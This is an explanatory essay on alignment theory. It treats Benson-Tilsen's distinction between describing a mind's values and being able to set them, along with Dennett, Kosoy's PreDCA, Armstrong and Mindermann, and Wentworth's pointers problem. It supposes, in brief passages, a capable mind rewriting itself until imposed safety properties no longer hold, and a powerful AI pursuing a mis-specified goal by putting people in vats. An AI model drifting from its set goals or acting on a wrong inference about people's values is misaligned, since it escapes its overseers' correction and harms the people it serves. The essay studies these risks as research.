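# Descriptive versus specifiable values: can values found in a mind be targeted?

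## The argument: describing a mind's values and being able to set them

Describing values and setting them are different tasks. An observer may describe a mind's values well, from its behaviour and even its inner workings, and still have no idea how to make that mind pursue something else.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them), drew this distinction in *Descriptive vs. specifiable values*, a short essay he wrote for his blog in November 2022 and crossposted to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in 2023. Descriptive values are those an observer ascribes to a mind because they summarise its behaviour or inner workings well. Specifiable values are those someone understands well enough to set them, or change them to chosen ones, with a known effect on the world.

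An alignment target is whatever developers try to aim an AI at, such as a person's values, an instruction or a written set of principles. In value learning, an AI infers what people value from evidence about them and then acts on what it infers. The AI needs a good description of the person's values, but its developers also need it to act on that description, and this depends on the AI's own values, which somebody has to set.

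### What a description of values is good for

Benson-Tilsen takes the idea of descriptive values from the literature on what one can infer about an agent from its behaviour and structure. He points to a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on the limits of such inference, and to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance.

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, a player traces the energy through the machine using the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of labour. From the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and trusts the hardware not to break down. From the intentional stance, the player ignores the machine's insides and predicts the most rational move, given a chess player's goals (checkmate, winning pieces),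 the rules, and the information the machine has about the board. Dennett thought the best programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance, so a human opponent did best to treat the machine as if it wanted to win.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the method in steps in *True Believers*. An observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Applied carelessly, the method fits almost anything. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like an agent whose only desire is to stay where it is. Dennett excluded the lectern because treating it as an agent predicts nothing that people didn't already know. The method is more useful when someone overhears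 a woman on the phone in her kitchen learning that her husband is bringing the boss to dinner, and asking him to pick up wine. The listener can predict that a car will stop outside within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A physicist who tracked only particles would need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction.

Benson-Tilsen does not dispute this. On his account, describing an agent by its values means treating its behaviour as a boundedly rational attempt (rational within limits of time, knowledge and brainpower) to push the world in certain directions. Such a description is compact, and it is enough for helping the agent, because once you know which way it is pushing, you can push the same way. The description even gives some control. Dennett remarked that people can use the intentional stance to design better traps, by reasoning about what an animal knows,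 likes and avoids. But baiting a trap with cheese changes the mouse's surroundings without changing its taste for cheese.

Dennett came close to the later distinction between describing a mind's values and being able to set them in a passing remark in 1971. He wrote that one adopts the intentional stance toward a computer as its opponent, the design stance as its redesigner, and the physical stance as its repairman. He also noted that the intentional stance works no matter what the machine is made of or how it originated. But he was classifying methods of prediction and did not ask what it would take to give a machine different goals.

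### Four questions about values that might have been otherwise

A good intentional description lets an observer work out many hypotheticals, such as what the mouse would do if the cheese were at the other hole. In all of these cases, the observer holds the mouse's liking for cheese fixed. Benson-Tilsen asks four questions about cases in which the liking itself varies.

People can know an agent's values well enough to predict what it will do without knowing what caused it to have those values and not others. Suppose a woman spends her weekends with a mountain rescue team. Her friends can correctly predict that she will go out in a storm. But they may not know whether she would have joined without a childhood accident, an uncle who climbed, or a free Saturday in the year she moved to the hills, because her conduct fits any of these histories.

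Benson-Tilsen next asks under what circumstances the agent will keep these values. A student who lives frugally on a small grant may stay frugal on a large salary, or may turn out never to have cared about thrift, and years of grocery receipts wouldn't show which. Benson-Tilsen has in mind an agent that rewrites itself until the old description no longer fits. People do a mild version of this when, for example, they enter a monastery partly to want less.

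Benson-Tilsen then asks how someone could change the values in a specific direction, or to a specific state, so that the modified agent has some specific effect on the world. The specificity matters because merely changing values is easy. A bad head teacher can put a colleague off teaching within a year, but nobody knows how to turn that colleague's devotion to teaching into an equal devotion to dentistry, and a more detailed description of the devotion doesn't obviously help.

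The remaining question is how someone could change an agent's ontogeny, the process that made it what it is (such as evolution, upbringing or training), so that it ends up with other, specific values. If parents give two children the same piano lessons, one may become a keen pianist while the other never touches the instrument. The parents can describe each child's tastes, but they would be guessing if they tried to raise another pianist. Dog breeders have more control. By choosing which dogs to mate, they get animals that are eager to herd sheep, and they did this for centuries without finding anything in a dog's brain that they could edit. Someone can therefore shape a mind's values through the process that makes it without being able to change them in the finished mind, so an answer to one of the four questions need not answer the others.

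All four questions contain the word "values", which Benson-Tilsen would rather not rely on. He proposes asking instead about the directions in which a mind ends up pushing the world. He thinks the questions are then more likely to have answers and depend less on assumptions about what values are. For example, suppose a charity's founder sincerely says she cares about the homeless, but her decisions over twenty years mostly enlarge the charity. People are much more likely to find out where her decisions pushed the world than to settle what she "really" values.

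These directions, leaving aside reversible steps along the way, are a mind's ultimate effects. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen judges the concept of values by whether it lets people usefully ask what a mind's values would have to be like for someone to specify those effects. He calls our present idea of values "promissory", meaning a starting point that he expects inquiry to revise and perhaps replace with several better concepts.

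The substitution is imperfect because effects depend on skill and luck as well as on aims. A devoted surgeon with a tremor may do harm, and changing his values would not fix that. The gap between aims and effects is smaller for a mind capable enough to get most of what it aims at, which is the kind of mind alignment researchers worry about most.

### Two tea drinkers

An example that is not Benson-Tilsen's illustrates the difference. Two agents use the same office kitchen, and both always choose tea over coffee. The first, the searcher, has a table in which tea scores 10 and coffee scores 4. Before acting, it predicts which drink each possible action would lead to, looks up the scores, and takes the action that leads to the highest. The second, the habit agent, has no table and predicts nothing. Seeing the kettle makes it reach for the green tin of tea, smelling coffee makes it step back,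 and four o'clock makes it walk to the tea shelf.

"Prefers tea to coffee" describes both agents, and a host who wants to please them needs to know nothing more. To make the searcher prefer coffee, someone only has to swap its two scores. All of its other abilities then work towards getting coffee, so if the coffee is locked away, it will look for the key. The habit agent has no scores to swap. If a trainer redirected its reach towards the brown tin, it might still open the tin, smell the coffee and step backwards. The trainer could change the habits one at a time and eventually get a coffee drinker, at least in that kitchen. But the trainer can't tell from the phrase "prefers tea" which habits the agent has, or what it will do in a café where the tins are a different colour.

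Philosophers have long known that one description can fit different machinery. Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional stance*, counted any system that the stance predicts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of Lancaster University teaching notes, describes a case in which Mary, Ruth and Sally are the same intentional system, although Ruth copies Mary's design and Sally's is different. In machine learning, Beren Millidge draws a related distinction between direct optimisers, which compute the best-scoring option on the spot, and amortised ones, which apply a response they learned earlier. *Beren's Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, a commentary on his taxonomy, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with humans as a hybrid.

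The two agents in the tea example stop behaving alike if someone locks the cupboard or repaints the tins, so an observer who watched for longer could tell them apart. Dennett made a similar point in *True Believers*. The states of a bare thermostat have so little meaning that the same device could just as well regulate the water in a tank. As it gains eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations of its inner states remain possible. A rich description of behaviour therefore constrains what is inside an agent, but it doesn't establish that the agent contains a table. An observer might end up with a complete catalogue of the habit agent's triggers. That catalogue would be an excellent description of the agent's inner workings and would offer many small places to intervene, but no single place where a person could write "coffee".

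### The explicit utility maximiser

The searcher is a toy version of the one case that Benson-Tilsen works through, an idealised agent with a utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible world a score, and the agent tries to make that score as high as it can. Since the agent is rarely certain where an action will lead, it weights each score by a probability. For each action *a*, it adds up P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*) over all possible worlds *w*, where P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of *w* if the agent does *a*, and U(*w*) is the score of *w*. It then takes the action with the largest sum.

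Suppose the agent scores tea 10 and coffee 4, as in the tea table. The canteen upstairs serves tea on 80% of days, the one downstairs serves it on 30%, and each serves coffee otherwise. Going upstairs has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and going downstairs has 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so the agent goes upstairs. If we swap the scores for tea and coffee, the totals become 5.2 and 8.2, and the agent goes downstairs, even though its knowledge of the canteens and its way of choosing are the same.

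In Benson-Tilsen's version, the utility function is a distinct component inside the agent that takes in a world and outputs a score. This answers what he calls an auxiliary question, which is how the values mechanistically determine the behaviour. They supply the criterion by which the agent selects actions. Some of the questions about counterfactuals then look easy. One could get an agent that causes a certain kind of world by changing the function so that it scores such worlds highly. The same reasoning seems to cover ontogeny, since a different function could be installed when the agent is built, though he spells out only the case of modification.

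Nobody has found such a box in people. Benson-Tilsen writes that humans have many in-built determiners of behaviour, but that these do not fully make up what we call our values. In *Ah Motiva 2* he adds that a human value is not a single chunk of brain matter, concept or plan. A friendship, for instance, consists partly of patterns of attention, such as being quicker to notice a friend on the street than a distant acquaintance.

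The phrase "utility function" can mislead because people use it both for an observer's summary of a mind's choices and for a working part of the mind. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* separates several senses, including a function that an observer extrapolates. A parliament, which Benson-Tilsen discusses in *Ah Motiva 2*, illustrates the difference. An observer could study its past decisions and work out an ordering of possible worlds that fits them. But the members reached those decisions by debate and negotiation, under rules about who may speak and who controls what. They never consulted the ordering, so rewriting it would not change the next vote.

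Even the agent with a real box is only a "quasi-example" for Benson-Tilsen. He points to the problems of embedded agency, which arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Its box is a physical object that the agent or anything else might alter. The utility function also needs a settled set of possible worlds to score, and the agent had to learn what those worlds are, which may have changed its values. And to "change the utility function", whoever opens the box still has to write a rule that picks out the worlds they want. He calls the answer clear "at least qualitatively", which seems about right.

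Benson-Tilsen claims only that an account of an agent's values "might be" a good description without showing how to redirect the agent. He doesn't prove that a description must lack this information, or estimate how often it does. The searcher refutes the stronger claim, because any proper description of its inner workings will include the table, which is what one would edit to redirect it. Benson-Tilsen sees no clear value component in humans, but the essay makes no claim about the AI systems that companies actually train.

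## What a mind would need for its values to be specifiable

In April 2023 Benson-Tilsen returned to asking what determines the directions in which a mind ends up pushing the world, a question he prefers to the one about values. He defines a mind's effects as all the differences between the world with that mind in it and the world without it. He sets aside the size of the effects, since a stronger mind has larger ones whatever its goals. He then considers several natural answers and explains why none of them helps someone who wants to choose the effects.

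### Why a full causal account is not enough

Everything about a mind determines its effects, including all of its neurons or transistors, along with the data it sees and the tasks it faces. There may be no shorter explanation of this kind, because nearly everything in a mind affects nearly everything else. But someone who wants different effects can't tell from this explanation what to change. Benson-Tilsen imagines a person who asks "Why did you move your hand like that?" and gets a list of the neurons that fired. The person only wanted to hear that the hand's owner was trying to make a snapping noise. A superintelligence might work that out from the list, but the person can't.

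He makes the same point about computers. An engineer asked where a computer does addition might point to the arithmetic circuits, but adding very large numbers also uses the memory, adding large arrays may use the graphics chip, and the code matters too. The engineer could correctly say that addition happens somewhere in the machine, but that answer would be useless.

The full causal account contains all the information, but in a form that most readers can't use, so whether a mind's values are specifiable depends partly on who is trying to specify them. Benson-Tilsen therefore brings in a specifier, a person or process outside the mind that tries to determine its ultimate effects. He suggests that it matters little who the specifier is, since nearly anyone who wants to redirect a mind has to understand the same structure. He then partly retracts this, because one specifier might alter the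 training data while another changes the mind's machinery directly. The retraction seems right, since a dog breeder and a brain surgeon need to know very different things.

Some specifiers could do without any of this understanding by running the mind, checking its effects and adjusting it until they got the effects they wanted. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this works if the specifier can check every effect, but nobody can do that even for a program that sorts lists. There are 2^320 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A powerful mind is harder still, because some of its effects would be irreversible and the specifier wouldn't get another try. Breeders and teachers use this method anyway, and it mostly works in conditions like the ones they checked, but it gives them much less assurance about other conditions.

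### What a specifier could use

Benson-Tilsen therefore looks for something within the mind that a specifier could set. It should be small compared with the mind but comprehensive, so that once you know it, you can learn nothing more about where the mind pushes the world by studying the remaining details. In the tea example, the searcher's table of scores comes close.

It should also be stable, because a highly capable mind will rewrite itself. Benson-Tilsen expects such a mind to override anything merely hardwired, such as a rule that dictates particular actions, once the rule gets in the way of some deeper organising force. In a later note, *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, he argues that a highly capable mind keeps learning, that some of this learning changes it deeply, and that strong goals act on every part of it. He concludes that no property, including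 "this machine doesn't kill all humans", survives this unless something actively keeps it in place.

One reader doubted that even an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines the mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses. He expects major changes to the parts that people now regard as core architecture. If he is right, some part of the mind will last, but someone trying to specify its values today may not be able to tell which part.

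The specifier also has to know that the chosen element determines the effects, and has to be able to express what they want through it. Benson-Tilsen doubts that neurons, transistors or a network's weights could be that element, because people's values aren't about such things. He allows for a translation between the specifier's language and the mind's. For example, a photographer can make a picture warmer with a slider, changing millions of pixel values without looking at any of them. The slider works because somebody wrote software that connects "warmer" to the pixels, and nobody has written the equivalent for making a mind "kinder".

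Benson-Tilsen calls it a shell game to object that whoever builds a mind thereby specifies its effects. If outsiders design and govern a mind in every detail, it has no ideas of its own, and people want such a mind largely for its ideas. If it comes up with new ideas, the manufacturer still has to explain what directs them. Benson-Tilsen is therefore asking about minds that grow mostly under their own power from a seed that people could feasibly build. He grants that some of these minds may contain nothing small that determines their effects. He also allows that what determines them might be a virtue the mind holds to or a procedure it follows, rather than an object like a table of scores.

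### Telopheme, telophore and telotect

In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), Benson-Tilsen coined the three words in the title. A telopheme is an element of a mind that expresses the mind's ultimate effects. His example is the utility function of an idealised agent that stands outside its world and can do anything in it. The function is compact compared with the behaviour it leads to, and anyone who can inspect the agent can see that the world will end up in whatever state the function scores highest. As in the 2022 essay, rewriting the function would redirect the agent, provided that the specifier's language for describing possible worlds translates faithfully into the agent's. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "big if".

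A utility function does nothing by itself. If someone tapes a copy of the searcher's table inside the habit agent's cupboard and swaps the two scores, the habit agent will still reach for the green tin. In Benson-Tilsen's words, such a table is "just an inscription on a box". The habit agent lacks a telophore, the minimal structure that turns what the telopheme specifies into effects. He came close to this idea in *Control* (2022), where he considered an agent minus its utility function. Two agents with quite different goals could have the same decision-making machinery, and he wanted a way to talk about what they share.

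Benson-Tilsen rejects defining the telophore as the rest of the agent, because nobody could then confirm that a utility function controlled the agent without understanding the entire mind. A specifier can rely on the agent's beliefs without knowing them all, as long as the specifier knows that the agent forms them in a way that makes them accurate, for example by weighing each hypothesis by how well it predicted what the agent observed. Similarly, a mathematician can trust a theorem prover to draw only valid conclusions without knowing what they will be. This is the most hopeful part of his scheme, since it would let people have well-founded confidence in a mind that knows far more than they do.

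The telophore has to include more than the agent's rule for making decisions, because that rule is useless without a model of where each action leads. The telophore may even extend beyond the mind. If a human can modify a mind at will, an explanation of why one of the mind's goals persists has to include the fact that the human left that goal alone.

The telotect is whatever builds the telophore and writes the telopheme. For humans it includes evolution. Benson-Tilsen also describes an agent that follows causal decision theory, the rule of choosing actions by what they cause. This agent rewrites itself to follow a subtler rule that leads to different choices in some situations. The original rule helped produce the final agent but is no longer in it, so it belongs to the telotect, not the telophore. A specifier who had carefully studied the original rule would be wrong about how the final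 agent decides.

Benson-Tilsen thinks humans have no telopheme, "at least not yet", but he suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore. His example is a childless person's drive to protect any children they might have, which becomes the pursuit of a goal when there is a particular child to protect.

He later added in brackets that this seemed a strange way of putting it. Rules about what a drive may attach to are themselves a kind of preference, so the telophore already contains some of what the telopheme was supposed to specify. He had the same problem with a mind that has to reinterpret its goals after learning something new. He first assigned the reinterpreting to the telotect, then decided that a preference for resolving ambiguities one way rather than another must count as part of the telopheme. If such preferences draw on the whole mind, he wrote, "then the telopheme idea is just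 confused". He also told a reader that liking a certain process should count as a value in its own right, which makes the telopheme and telophore even harder to distinguish.

These doubts do not affect the point about the taped-up table. Anyone who finds something labelled "goals" in a mind still has to show that the rest of the mind acts on it. But the words describe the idealised agent much better than they describe people, the only minds we know well that have reshaped the Earth.

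### When new understanding replaces old concepts

Benson-Tilsen set out one of his two main reasons for pessimism about setting a mind's values in October 2022, when he asked whether a mind that gains new understanding must also change its values. A mind with large effects has to learn a great deal, and some of what it learns will replace its old concepts. If its goals are stated in those old concepts, the mind faces an ontological crisis, in which it has to work out what the goals mean in the new ones, and there may be several reasonable translations.

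Suppose a woman leaves her fortune to a trust whose only aim is to save the giraffe from extinction. Geneticists later conclude that giraffes are four species. If three die out, has the trust failed? The founder's instructions don't settle this, and she never decided it herself, so the trustees have to.

He turns this into a dilemma. If an agent makes a large body of new understanding part of its own thinking, its values shift along with its concepts. If it keeps the new understanding separate from its own thinking, something else has to do the thinking that develops and applies it, and may have conflicting aims. For instance, a minister who can't follow nuclear physics has to rely on physicists, and can't fully check whether their advice also serves purposes of their own.

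Benson-Tilsen doesn't prove either half, and he says it isn't clear that new understanding has to change values. One solution he suggests is to let the new understanding recommend actions, but to follow a recommendation only if its consequences have an unambiguous meaning in the old concepts. Under this policy, the trustees could pay for a vaccine that protects every giraffe, but they would have no guidance if they could afford to save only one of the four species. An agent would also have to pass up much of what it had learned to do.

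Some aims easily survive a change of concepts. In *Control*, Benson-Tilsen describes a householder who heats a house with materials that an alchemical handbook lists as high in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The householder learns about oxidation and goes on burning the same materials. Many everyday aims are probably like this. The argument is stronger against aims like the trust's, where the new concepts divide up what the agent cared about. A specifier can't easily tell in advance which aims will be affected this way.

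### Values that run through a whole mind

His other reason for pessimism, in *Ah Motiva 2*, is that a human value is made up of many parts of a mind that also do other work. He picks some blueberries and asks where the value is in him. The circuits that move his hands are suited to their size and shape. His visual cortex has practised on blueberries and brings them to his attention sooner than someone else's would, and his spatial memory keeps track of the nearest ones.

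Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that these are only tools serving a deeper liking. To like blueberries, he says, he has to know what they are, and he learned that by handling them. With different hands he would have learned it another way, but something would have had to do what his hands did.

In the friendship example, the habit of noticing a friend in the street can revive a lapsed friendship, so one part of the friendship helps to repair the rest. If values generally work like this, a specifier who changed one part of a value might find that the other parts changed it back. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that if someone deleted everything a person knew about a friend and left only a feeling of warmth, the feeling might soon fade.

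But a small cause can change a value even if that value is spread across a mind. A single bout of food poisoning can put someone off a food for years without affecting their hands or eyesight. Removing a liking this way is much easier than installing a chosen one, and a taste for fruit is very different from a mind's ultimate effects. Still, the blueberry example doesn't show that a specifier would have to rebuild the whole mind.

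Benson-Tilsen makes this claim firmly only about humans as they are now. To the suggestion that a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate from its abilities, he answers "Maybe!" Even humans can partly separate the two. For example, someone could write down in a trusted place that a certain person is a good friend, and that message alone might then lead to some of the behavior that scattered habits would otherwise produce.

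He thinks a different sort of value could survive new understanding, and his example is again about a parliament: the wish to make decisions through one. This value isn't a list of favoured outcomes, so it can still be applied to new kinds of questions. It can govern many parts of a mind without being spread through them, and he compares it to a table on which many things rest. To last, the parliament has to be able to absorb new technologies and even new ways of thinking, or power will pass to whoever can use them.

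Someone who installed the parliament in a mind would know how the mind would decide but not what it would do. Benson-Tilsen notes that extracting the parliament's preferences in advance might mean simulating the entire proceedings. Such a value would be only partly specifiable, because the specifier wouldn't know its effect on the world. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants decisions to be fair, but not to someone who wants a particular outcome.

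### The 2026 exchange about agency

On 17 February 2026, Cole Wyeth posted *We are confused about agency* on LessWrong. Its title is a common slogan in agent foundations, the field that studies what agents are and how they work. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page opens with much the same claim, that there are "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents". Wyeth, who works in the field, thought there was about a 65% chance that the slogan wrongly describes what people know. He pointed to the large literature on agency in economics, statistics, decision theory and elsewhere. He thought agency might be like life, which has a few general principles and many different mechanisms.

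Benson-Tilsen replied in the comments that a biologist who didn't know about Darwinian evolution or how genes regulate one another would lack fundamental concepts. He said researchers had left his own question, about what determines a mind's effects, more or less untouched.

Wyeth doubted that this question has a clear general answer. He asked what determines how an embryo or an ecosystem develops, and quoted Benson-Tilsen's 2023 admission that there may be no answer. Benson-Tilsen agreed that there is probably no fully general answer, but he rejected the comparisons. In his view, an embryo is easy to disrupt and won't correct its course, whereas a mind can aim itself, at least to a large degree. Embryos can recover better than he suggests. If an experimenter separates the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, each can grow into a complete larva. But an embryo doesn't form a new plan when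 it meets an obstacle it has no inherited response to, so the comparison leaves open whether minds have something that directs them. Wyeth's objection is a reason to doubt that one answer covers every mind, but Benson-Tilsen had never promised such an answer.

Wyeth also objected to Benson-Tilsen's claim that designing a mind with specifiable effects is premature until people understand what determines the effects of minds in general. Wyeth argued that it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. Programmers can't verify arbitrary programs, but they can write programs that they can verify. For example, nobody can test a sorting program on every list, but a programmer can write one in a form that allows a proof that it always sorts correctly.

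Benson-Tilsen conceded that the statement was incorrect as Wyeth had read it, and that people may not need to understand all or most minds. But he stood by the passage as part of a longer train of thought about a tension: people need to design only one mind that works, but to do that they must understand minds somewhat more generally. He said he didn't know how much more.

They still disagreed about where to start. Wyeth thought that studying what a mind is was a strategic mistake, because the real target is something narrower, such as what trust is. By trust he meant both people's grounds for relying on an AI and the AI's willingness to let people correct it. Benson-Tilsen answered that a mind may rewrite itself, so researchers who don't understand minds can't tell which of its elements will last, and a theory of trust might describe one that doesn't. He does believe some things can last.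 For example, he thinks he could decide never to pointlessly torture a person and keep to that however much he changed himself.

Wyeth's remarks give this reply some support. He noted that even agents with a sound theoretical justification tend to become opaque as they run, though he saw this as a problem of communication. A programmer who proves a sorting program correct knows from the start what "sorted" means, and that meaning stays fixed, but the designer of a mind that learns would have to prove something about goals whose terms the mind may later reinterpret. Designing one mind is therefore easier than understanding all minds, but the designer still has to work out whether that mind's values can be specified.

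Near the end, Wyeth proposed a narrower slogan, "We are confused about AI alignment", which Benson-Tilsen thought lost something important. He rejected the idea that people understand agents and how agents relate to their goals "as long as you're not trying to change" those goals. This goes further than his 2022 essay, which accepted that people can describe an agent's values well. If understanding an agent just means predicting it, Dennett's example of the overheard phone call refutes this denial. The denial is more plausible if understanding includes knowing what keeps the goals in place, because a mind that keeps learning may change its goals even when nobody is trying to change them.

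## Learning human values: when a description is enough

Most people who want an AI to learn human values want it to find out what people care about and help them get it, not to change what they care about. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a description of those values can be enough for helping. A carer who knows that an old man likes to sleep with the window open can help him without knowing why he likes it or how to make him prefer it shut.

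In value learning, developers give the AI one goal, such as "help this person get what they value", and the AI infers from evidence what the person values. Developers therefore have to set only the AI's values. They don't have to find the person's values in the brain or learn how to write new ones there.

### The case for relying on a description

An AI that can predict what people will write, buy and argue about must learn a lot about what they want, so developers may get much of the description of human values as a by-product. The AI can also improve this description while its goal stays the same. If an old man starts to feel the cold, the AI can learn this and shut the window. An AI can also easily recognise some values that would be hard to edit. A friendship may consist of a hundred scattered habits, but an AI can help two friends meet without finding them all.

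*Descriptive vs. specifiable values* cites a post by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, about whether behaviour alone can show that something has goals and what they are. Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, discussed in *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, measures how much reward an agent collects across many environments, so someone has to specify the reward. Kosoy wants a precise definition of intelligence that can also be used to identify the agent's goal from its behaviour.

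The obvious definition, that an agent has a goal if its behaviour is the best way to achieve it, fails because any behaviour is the best way to achieve the goal of behaving exactly like that. Kosoy therefore compares lengths. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, and let a policy be a complete rule for what to do in every situation. In the simpler of her two versions, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs such that every policy π that does at least as well by them satisfies

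K(π) ≥ K(U) + D + *g*,

where D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point. In other words, the goal is short, but every way of achieving it that well is long. Dennett's lectern scores about zero, because "do nothing" is as short as any goal that would explain it.

In PreDCA, an alignment protocol Kosoy proposed later, an AI uses this kind of definition to infer its user's utility function and then acts to maximize it.

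### Three explanations of one chess player

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 why such inference is difficult. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour, but an observer sees only the behaviour.

Suppose a woman usually beats her friends at chess. She may want to win and choose the moves she expects to help, which makes her a rational planner with reward R. Or she may want to lose but always choose the moves that serve this aim worst, which makes her an anti-rational planner with reward −R. Or she may want nothing and answer each position with a fixed move, which makes her reward zero. All three explanations predict the same moves in every possible game, so watching more games won't show which one is right.

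Someone who only wants to predict her next move can ignore the difference. But someone who wants to help her should whisper good moves in the first case, bad moves in the second, and nothing in the third. So although a description can be enough for helping, as Benson-Tilsen points out, it can also fit all of someone's behaviour and still mislead a helper.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as most people would, doesn't pick out the right one. A planner and a reward together produce the behaviour, so describing both takes at least about as many bits as describing the behaviour. The fixed-move explanation is close to this minimum because it is just the behaviour plus a note that the reward is zero. The anti-rational explanation is only two minus signs longer than the rational one. The true explanation is probably longer than the fixed-move one because it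 also includes which of the woman's moves were mistakes. If she loses her queen when she is tired, her behaviour is the same whether or not she meant to, so recording that she didn't mean to takes extra bits.

A commenter on Kosoy's post pointed out that economists and philosophers already knew that choices alone don't determine preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann went further by showing that favoring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem.

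### What observers have to assume

Everyone will still correctly guess that the woman wants to win, because people assume that others are roughly rational, as in Dennett's intentional stance. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that an observer needs some assumption of this kind and can't get it from the behaviour, but good assumptions may still be easy to find.

One option is to assume that people make particular kinds of error. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer preferences from behaviour using a model of how people plan, which allows for false beliefs and giving in to temptation. Suppose a tourist walks across town to a restaurant that closed last month. Researchers who allow for ignorance will infer that he wanted dinner, while those who assume he knew about the closure will infer that he wanted to visit a closed restaurant.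 This method works well as long as the researchers have included the right errors in their model.

People also care about far more than they ever show in their choices. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that an AI can infer values people haven't shown, because people derive some values from other values by reasoning. If a father values his daughter's health and believes that damp harms her lungs, an AI can infer that he would value a dry flat, even if he has never had a choice of flats. But the AI still needs to know some of his values to start with, and has to assume that he reasons sensibly.

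Looking inside the brain could solve part of the problem. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* treats preferences as regularities that observers find in actions, and proposes studying the process that generates decisions. It tentatively identifies values with valence, meaning how good or bad things feel. Such research could refute the fixed-move explanation of the chess player by showing that her brain compares moves. It would have more trouble with the minus signs. If a group of cells fires more as she gets closer to winning, the firing could represent a reward that she pursues or a penalty that she perversely pursues. To tell which, researchers would again have to assume that people mostly go after what they want.

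Kosoy's approach builds this assumption into a formula. In PreDCA, the probability that a user has the utility function U is proportional to

2^−K(U) / F(U),

where F(U) is the share of policies, counting short ones more heavily, that would do at least as well by U as the user does. A goal scores well if it is short and few policies would achieve it as well as the user does.

Suppose "win at chess" takes 100 bits to describe, and only 2^−300 of all policies win as often as the woman does. Winning then scores 2^−100 / 2^−300 = 2^200. Nearly every policy is at least as good at losing as she is, so losing scores only about 2^−100. Wanting nothing scores at most 1, since every policy satisfies it equally well. The goal of making exactly her moves also scores only about 1, because its description is as long as the behaviour it explains. Winning therefore scores highest, by a factor of about 2^200.

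This is the best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it doesn't refute them, because the formula assumes people do better than chance at getting what they want. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined utility functions, and presented this as opposed to Armstrong's position. She later wrote that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might work. She also said that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves someone's utility function, not necessarily to identify it. If the same help would be best under two candidate functions, an AI doesn't have to choose between them.

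A commenter on PreDCA described two utility functions that ordinary human behaviour serves about equally well but that call for very different help. One values happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain. The other values happiness as people would understand it on reflection, so keeping everyone's brain in a vat of pleasant chemicals wouldn't count. The chemical version is probably shorter, and if it is 50 bits shorter, the formula makes it about a quadrillion times more probable.

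The mistake would hardly matter if the helper were as weak as a human, because almost anything a friend can do to cheer you up serves both functions. But a very powerful AI could build the vats, so a description good enough for ordinary help may not be good enough for an AI that can do things no human has ever had the chance to choose or refuse.

### Values in a person's own model of the world

An AI that has worked out what someone values still has to find that thing in the world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this the pointers problem. People value things in their own model of the world, including things they never observe. For example, a sailor wants his wife to be happy while he is at sea, not just to write cheerful letters. To help him, an AI has to find what corresponds to her happiness in its own model, which differs from his.

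This is fairly easy for a wife, but much harder for a villager who wants to keep her ancestors' spirits content. If the AI's model contains no spirits, it might tend the graves, protect the customs the spirits stand for, or decide there is nothing to do. A complete record of the villager's beliefs and wishes wouldn't settle which of these counts as helping. An agent in an ontological crisis faces a similar problem with its own goals, but the villager hasn't changed her mind about anything.

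One of Wentworth's commenters doubted that there is a single correct account of a person's values to point to. He compared such accounts to fractions that approximate pi. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is more accurate, and 355/113 is even more accurate, but no fraction equals pi. The best one depends on what you need it for. Similarly, a person may want a cigarette according to a model of her at one level of detail, and want to quit according to a model at another.

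Wentworth replied that having many possible models doesn't make the thing they describe ambiguous. He imagined programming a utility function into a robot. An engineer who studied the robot's circuits might ascribe different goals to it than one who studied its code, but "the utility function I programmed" would still refer to one thing. This is right about the robot because somebody put the function there. Whether it is also right about people depends on their having something comparable, which Benson-Tilsen doubts. If they don't, somebody has to decide what the description is for before an AI can look for the best one. For example, an AI needs a different description of a smoker's values to help her through the afternoon than to plan her next ten years.

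### An AI that is unsure what to value

One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's LessWrong essay proposed that an AI should hold its values as probabilities. For example, it might be 90% sure that a possible world is worth about a certain amount, but avoid that world because of a 10% chance that it is terrible. Another commenter replied that the idea was reasonable, but linked to an article on the problem of fully updated deference.

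*Desiderata for a model of human values* describes a 2011 suggestion by Daniel Dewey that an AI could score each action by its average utility across a pool of possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and take the action with the highest score. It also notes that this method gives no way to judge whether any function in the pool is correct. CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, develops a related idea in assistance games, where an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The hope is that this uncertainty will lead the AI to ask questions and let people stop it.

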